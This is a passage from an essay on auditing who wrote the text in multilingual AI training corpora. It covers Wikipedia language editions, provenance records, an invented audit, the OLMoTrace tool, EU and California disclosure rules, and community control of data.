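Suppose the articles on temples are 0.40 apart in Hindi and Chinese and 0.20 apart in Persian and Indonesian. The calibrated distance is 0.011 for the first pair and 0.093 for the second, so the Persian and Indonesian articles differ more than one would expect, although their raw distance is smaller. The table shows the averages from three programs.

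| Subject | LaBSE | MPNet | CMLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | +0.034 | +0.010 | +0.004 |
| Politics | +0.005 | −0.026 | −0.042 |
| Popular culture | −0.009 | −0.019 | −0.041 |
| Science and technology | −0.024 | −0.032 | −0.063 |

All three programs rank religion as the most varied subject and science as the least. However, religion is significantly above the neutral level only with LaBSE, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the difference. Among political topics, the editions describe democracy similarly but differ widely on censorship.

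Matsui and colleagues found a similar pattern when they studied which articles editors work on. Editions resembled one another in their editing of science articles and differed more on conspiracy theories. Their study measured the attention articles received and Chen's measured the content, so the two support each other with different evidence.

Chen's comparison with real translations is better evidence that the Wikipedia editions have content of their own. Professional translations of the same sentences into the 20 languages were only 0.062 apart on average, while Wikipedia articles on neutral subjects, such as iron and the colour blue, were 0.215 apart.

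Differences between Wikipedia's language editions may not be cultural. Two neighbours writing independently about iron would also choose different facts and phrases. A useful control would be to compare independent articles on the same concept in one language, such as those in Chinese Wikipedia and Baidu's encyclopedia, though censorship would add other differences. Chen also warns that editions are "neither nations nor cultures". The Chinese edition, for example, mostly reflects contributors in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the diaspora. A distinctive article on sacrifice may also misreport what most speakers of the language believe about it.

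### What representation can reasonably require

Wikipedia's rules forbid editors to put their own opinions in articles. *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (Johnson and Lescak, 2022) describes Wikipedia as a tertiary source, which depends on what has already appeared in reliable publications. If a third of a country's people believe a false rumour about vaccines, a third of their Wikipedia's article on vaccines shouldn't endorse it. A difference between an encyclopedia and an opinion survey therefore isn't necessarily a fault in the encyclopedia.

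Wikipedia's editors choose the subjects and the emphasis, and its language editions differ in which sources they consider reliable. An auditor can reasonably expect an edition to cover what matters to its speakers and to describe their disputes fairly, but has to look for the speakers' own opinions in other text, such as forums, letters and interviews. A developer who has little besides Wikipedia and the Bible in a language has very little evidence of what its speakers think.

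Another objection is that a small minority has always produced written culture. Clergy, officials and aristocrats wrote much of what survives from earlier centuries, and *War and Peace* is part of Russian culture even though Tolstoy was a count. A few dozen Wikipedia volunteers may be no different. This is a fair defence of the Inari Sámi edition, which seven or eight people created. It doesn't apply to the Scots edition, much of which an outsider wrote, or to the Egyptian one, much of which a program wrote.

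Tolstoy's novel also became part of Russian culture because generations of Russians read it, taught it and argued about it. Few Greenlanders seem to have wanted the Greenlandic Wikipedia. An auditor could test for such acceptance by asking speakers whether they use a text and recognise the life it describes. Having few authors is no reason to reject a corpus if they belong to the community or its members accept their work. Developers still shouldn't present the outlook of those few as everyone's. They also have less excuse for leaving other people out, because far more people can write now than in Tolstoy's time.

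Much of a culture is knowledge that only some of its members have, so a corpus that represents the population proportionally can still miss it. If one speaker in 10,000 is a traditional healer, a proportional corpus with 10,000 authors would include one healer, and a model would learn almost nothing about medicinal plants. To cover such knowledge, a developer should deliberately include more specialists than their share of the population.

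It is less clear who should decide what to include. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) points out that language-technology research rarely defines culture and instead uses stand-ins such as region, language or food. Leaving the decision to a few recognised authorities would be risky, as the Croatian edition showed. A better aim is to include enough text from specialists, ordinary people and each side of the main disagreements for a model to learn from all of them. Exact proportions matter mainly when someone uses the text to estimate how common a view is.

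Finally, no corpus can match every definition of the population, as the case of Swahili showed. People may not use their country's national language online. Essfors and Baumann (2026) found in *WikiLingDiv* that 66% of Wikipedia page views from Kazakhstan between 2015 and 2024 went to the Russian edition and 25% to the Kazakh one. Page views measure reading rather than writing, but they suggest that Kazakh text alone would miss much of the country's intellectual life.

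The people who use a model may be another population. Naous and colleagues note that Arabic speakers outside the Arab world might prefer a model that reflects the culture around them.

Some choices are still better than others. Spain has more than its share of very active Spanish Wikipedia editors whether the population is native speakers or residents of Spanish-speaking countries. Template articles that no Egyptian chose or checked don't count as Egyptian authorship under any definition. But if native speakers wrote half of a Swahili corpus, their share of the text would be about nine times their share of all Swahili speakers, and only half of what a corpus of native speakers would need. The auditor therefore has to name the population next to the figure.

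## Recording provenance and auditing closed corpora

An auditor who has traced a language's text should record the findings so the next auditor doesn't have to repeat the work. The record needs one entry for each source, or one for each kind of text if a source mixes very different kinds, such as articles by people and articles by bots. The table shows an invented entry for the human-written part of a small Wikipedia edition.

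| Field | Entry | Confidence and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Author group | About 60 volunteers, ten of whom wrote 70% of the text | High: public page histories |
| Place | Residents wrote 25% to 75% of the text | Low: profiles and editor counts by country |
| Command of the language | Two fluent readers accepted 170 of 200 passages | Medium: the readers disagreed about 12 others |
| Human or machine origin | Human, including corrected translations | Medium: tags, repeated phrases and the same readers |
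| Institutional control | Three active administrators, no sign of capture | Medium: public logs |
| Date of copy | 1 March 2026 | High: the developer's file |
| Weight in training | 12 million tokens, used once | High: the developer's settings |

Without the last column, a guess about where people live would look as reliable as the date of the copy. "Unknown" is a fine entry, but a blank is ambiguous. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) advises developers to state when they have no information or when a field doesn't apply.

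The record should also include the reasons for important decisions. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that dataset documentation usually turns a messy series of choices into a tidy story, so readers can't tell what the developers could have done differently. If developers discard most of the documents labelled Swahili, for example, they should record which other cut-offs they tried and why they rejected them.

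### Data statements and datasheets

Two proposals from 2018 cover much of what to record about a dataset's provenance. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman's data statements describe the people behind a dataset, including their age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class. They also describe the language variety and the time, place and intended audience of the text. Timnit Gebru and colleagues' datasheets are a list of questions about why someone made a dataset, what it contains, and how its makers collected, cleaned and maintain it.

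Data statements are better for identifying who wrote the text, and datasheets are better for tracing how it entered a corpus. But neither has a standard place to record how often a developer repeats a source in training, or how sure the compilers are of each answer. Both also work best when the compilers can find out who contributed, which is rarely possible with a web crawl.

Few datasets come close to completing either form. As reported earlier, only 18% of the language-technology datasets in one large catalogue had explicit evidence of a country. Model documentation is also patchy. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of 32,111 model pages on Hugging Face, which found that only 44.2% had a model card, the usual document describing a model. Web corpora such as FineWeb2 keep each document's address and crawl date, but do not record the author's home or command of the language.

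Some useful measures don't require identifying anyone. In *Towards Representative Pre-training Corpora for Arabic Natural Language Processing*, Alshahrani (2024) proposes DEPTH+, a version of Wikipedia's own score for how collaborative an edition is that excludes bot-created articles and bots' edits. A developer could add such a score to the record of every edition.

### An invented audit of 100 million tokens

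Suppose an auditor wants to know how much of a corpus residents of a country wrote independently. That means they chose the subject and the words themselves, without translating someone else's text or working for a state outlet. The auditor's records give these figures:

| Source | Tokens, millions | Independent text by residents, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, machine-made | 28 | 0 |
| Wikipedia, human-written | 12 | 3–9 |
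| Religious translation | 30 | 0 |
| State news | 20 | 0 |
| Other pages | 10 | 2–8 |
| Total | 100 | 5–17 |

Residents therefore wrote between 5% and 17% of the corpus independently. Both unknowns have a range of 6 million tokens, so they contribute equally to the uncertainty. The auditor should start with Wikipedia because its public histories make it easier to investigate. The auditor could draw 200 random passages from the human-written articles, find the account that wrote each one, and ask its owner where they live. If residents wrote half of the passages, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. Residents would then have written between 5.2 and 6.8 million of the 12 million tokens, and the range for their total would narrow to between 7.2 and 14.8 million.

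This works only if most editors reply. But if a few people wrote most of the text, the auditor can contact them first, since ten replies might settle where most of it came from.

The other pages have no public histories, so the auditor has to rely on bylines, "about" pages and letters to site owners. If 40% of the text is clearly by residents, 30% is clearly by others, and the auditor can't place the rest, then residents wrote 4 to 7 million of these 10 million tokens, ignoring sampling error in this second check. Adding the range from the Wikipedia sample gives a resident-written total of 9.2 to 13.8 million tokens.

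But the largest uncertainty may be in the state news row, which has no range. The auditor counted all 20 million tokens as written under state control. That is reasonable for a scripted article on a party congress, but less so for a local reporter's account of a football match. If half of the state news were reporters' own work on subjects they had chosen, the original estimate would rise from 5–17% to 15–27%. This 10-point shift is larger than either range in the table.

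The auditor could match state news articles against government scripts and news agency reports, then interview former staff about who chose the subjects. An article that matches neither may still have followed an editor's orders, so unscripted state news should have its own row.

An error in detecting machine-made articles would matter less. If those articles actually contained between 24 and 32 million tokens, and residents wrote 25% to 75% of the rest, the original estimate would widen to 4–20%.

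The developer's weighting can change the result even if every entry is correct. If the developer uses Wikipedia five times and everything else once, the training text grows to 260 million tokens, and machine-made Wikipedia articles rise from 28% to 54% of the total. The share that residents wrote independently rises slightly, to between 6.5% and 20%, because the repeated Wikipedia text also includes articles written by people.

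### Tracing a model's answers to open data

If a model's training data is open, an auditor can take something the model wrote and look for its source. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the largest model, the tool searches all 3.2 billion training documents, which contain 4.6 trillion tokens. It takes about 4.5 seconds to process a typical answer of around 450 tokens:

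1. It finds the passages in the answer that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the longest match at each point, but no match may run past the end of a sentence.
2. It selects the most distinctive passages, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To rank them, it multiplies together the frequencies of their tokens in the training data. Long passages with rare words have the lowest products, so they come first.
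3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and the whole answer.

The tool is fast because its developers sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. It can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, without scanning the documents.

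An auditor could ask OLMo how people in Tanzania celebrate weddings, then open the matching documents. Most web documents include their original URL, so the auditor could see whether they came from Tanzanian newspapers or foreign travel sites. To check whether the result was typical, the auditor could repeat the test with several hundred questions and count the sources.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. Many matches may also be only loosely relevant. When an expert rated the documents from an early version on a 0-to-3 scale, the top-ranked document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43.

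OLMoTrace also misses anything the model paraphrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code in which the researchers had changed the names of variables and functions. It did better than another method on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell 30 to 45 points behind that method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked, because each changed name broke the match and left short fragments that many documents shared.

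Wikipedia's template articles could cause a similar problem, because a model can reuse the sentence pattern with a different village and population. A model might also learn a fact from English text and state it in Swahili, which would leave no matching words. The code study offers a better method for programs, but there seems to be no comparable method for ordinary prose.

### What the EU makes developers publish

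The most widely used models have closed training data. The EU's AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. One stated purpose is to help companies that build on a model assess how diverse its data is, partly so that they can respect linguistic and cultural diversity. But the form covers little of what an auditor would need to make that assessment.

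| Field in a provenance record | What the EU summary must include |
|---|---|
| Author group and place | Regional or demographic details, if they are readily available, relevant and practicable to give |
| Command of the language | Nothing beyond the languages covered |
| Human or machine origin | Whether the developer had AI generate training data, and which models it used |
| Institutional control | Types of website crawled, such as news sites or government portals |
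| Date of copy | The latest collection date and the period of the developer's own crawling |
| Weight in training | One of three size ranges for all text together |
| Confidence | Nothing |

The Commission left out the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets. The three size ranges for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that SmolLM3, a small open model, is in the same range as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Maynard also notes that nobody outside the companies checks their answers.

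Developers have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data they used for that type of content. A collection of Hausa text would usually fall far below this, so a developer could train on it and mention it only in a general description of smaller datasets.

The duty to publish has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

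Companies were slow to comply. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries and one similar document from Microsoft. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. By early December, the *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker, run by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that apparently should have one but don't.

Many of the summaries contain little detail. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl as a source but didn't specify which crawls they had used. Later that month, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies, including some that had not published the form, how they complied with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande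 aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The Dublin researchers grade each summary using up to 242 checks, which they group into transparency and usefulness.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | A | A+ |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | A | A+ |
| Bielik v3 (Poland) | B+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
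| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

A high grade means that a developer completed the form well, but an auditor may still be unable to tell who wrote the text. The image model Bria 3.2 got an A for usefulness even though it was trained only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little information. Bielik's summary got a lower grade, partly because it refers readers to other documents for details. But its developers volunteered that they had used the Silesian and Kashubian editions of Wikipedia, which an auditor of those languages needs to know.

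California has had a similar law since 1 January 2026. It requires a "high-level summary" covering 12 kinds of information, including the data's sources and whether any of it is synthetic. OpenAI's summary, as Orr describes it, lists broad categories such as publicly available internet sources, licensed data and synthetic data. xAI is challenging the law in court as a threat to its trade secrets and free speech. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an appeal court heard from xAI on 18 November and hadn't published a decision ten days later.

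### Why a list of domains doesn't name authors

In the EU summary, a developer must list the top 10% of the domains it crawled itself, ranked by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported uncertainty over whether to rank domains separately for each type of content. If a developer ranked text and video together by file size, video sites could push most newspapers off the list.

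A complete list would still leave out much of the corpus, because Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, which the developer has to name without listing the domains in it. An auditor could look up the domains in Common Crawl's public index, but only if the developer says which crawls it used.

The list also covers all languages together. If a developer crawls 10 million domains, a weekly newspaper in Hausa might be one of the 50 largest sources in that language and still not be among the million largest overall.

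Developers need to give only the last two parts of each domain name, as in "example.com". Every language edition of Wikipedia would therefore appear as "wikipedia.org", so an auditor couldn't tell whether the developer had crawled the Croatian edition or the Serbian one. Read literally, the rule would also combine Tanzania's government sites into a single entry, "go.tz".

Even a full address identifies at most a publisher, as the examples of the Arabic and Hausa broadcasters show. The auditor needs bylines, page histories or the publisher's help to identify authors.

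### What outsiders can find out

Auditors can get more evidence from website owners. Crawlers normally identify themselves when they request a page, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that site owners can easily tell when its crawler has visited. An auditor could ask 50 local forums and 50 religious or government sites to search their server logs for the main developers' crawlers. If the crawlers had visited 45 of the institutional sites but only five of the forums, the developers' own crawls would probably contain little of what residents write to one another.

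A visit doesn't prove that the developer trained on the page, and without a visit the developer may still have trained on a copy from Common Crawl. The auditor can follow up with a memorisation test. The EU's notice also recommends that developers answer rightsholders who ask whether they used a particular site. A newspaper could ask on the auditor's behalf, but the developer doesn't have to reply.

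With such methods, an outsider examining the invented corpus might establish that the model had trained on Wikipedia, the Bible and state news, but not that these sources made up 40%, 30% and 20% of the text. Without those shares, they would have no basis for the estimate of 5% to 17%.

Developers could provide those figures without releasing the text. Liu and colleagues say their tool would work for any model if the company that runs it has the full training data. A company could therefore run an auditor's searches on its own computers and publish only the totals, such as tokens per language from government sites. Even a company that wants to hide its mix of sources from competitors could publish totals for Swahili or Hausa, because they would reveal little about a model trained mostly on English.

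### Cost and authors' safety

A large developer could easily pay for basic checks on one source in each of 1,000 languages. If two readers each spend five minutes on each of 200 passages, one source takes about 33 hours. All 1,000 would take about 33,000 hours, or 21 people working for a year. Finding two fluent readers for each language with no stake in the text would be harder, and more difficult questions, such as where authors live, take far longer to answer.

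A detailed record can put authors in danger. In the invented entry at the start of this section, ten people wrote 70% of the text, and anyone could use the public histories to find them. The public version should therefore use broad ranges or added noise, as Wikipedia's editor counts do, and leave out small groups. A trusted archive could keep a full version, but the auditor shouldn't create one if a government might seize it or order its release.

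Search tools have a similar drawback. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace can make personal information in the training data easier to find. That information was already public, but people previously had to know where to look.

### Text that speakers write for a corpus

If an audit finds too little text by residents, developers can ask speakers to write more. For Shivalika Singh and colleagues' 2024 Aya Dataset, some 3,000 volunteers wrote or edited about 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages. NusaWrites, a 2023 project by Samuel Cahyawijaya and colleagues, compared three ways to build corpora for languages of Indonesia: collecting text online, translating existing text, and having native speakers write paragraphs. The native speakers' paragraphs had the most varied vocabulary and the most cultural content.

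Few sources seem to report what such text costs or how much more a model gains from it than from the same amount of web text. If writers produce 400 words an hour, earn $8 an hour, and each word averages two tokens, five million tokens would take 6,250 hours and cost $50,000, plus recruiting and editing. In the invented corpus, these tokens would raise the share that residents wrote from 5–17% to about 10–21%.

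Four full-time writers could do the work in a year, but they would then have written between a quarter and a half of all the text by residents. Hiring 625 people for ten hours each would bring in many more views and kinds of knowledge, though it would be much harder to organise. If a foreign company asks everyone to describe a traditional festival, the corpus will have many descriptions of festivals and few complaints about the price of fuel. It would be better to let the writers choose most subjects and to record which ones the company set.

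### Who controls the text

Some communities don't want developers to use their text, or want to set conditions. Pava, Mullaney and colleagues report in *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* that many communities deeply distrust technology companies because of a long history of exploitation and recent ethical violations. They add that the Bible translations researchers find convenient remind many communities of colonial and missionary rule. A complete provenance record wouldn't answer that objection, which is to the source itself.

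Pava and colleagues cite Māori as a language in which communities have led the work and made good use of limited data. In 2018, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days by having volunteers read phrases aloud. It used the recordings to build speech recognition and controls who may use them. *Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026), a review of projects in Irish, Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut, argues that communities need this kind of authority over their data, whether they work with a government or a large company.

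Such control can conflict with outside auditing, because an auditor wants to search the text and the community may have good reasons to keep it private, for example if it includes sacred stories or medical knowledge. One compromise is to publish the provenance record but not the text, and to let the community choose an auditor who can read both. The record would then need another field for the conditions under which the authors gave their text. Developers should agree on those conditions before training, because deleting a story from a corpus doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

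It can also be unclear who speaks for a community. A language council, a church and a group of young activists may each claim to represent it, and speakers abroad may disagree with all three. A small group can take control of such a body, as it can of a Wikipedia edition. A developer who relies on one organisation's permission should record which organisation it was, how it chose its leaders, and whether individual authors could refuse.
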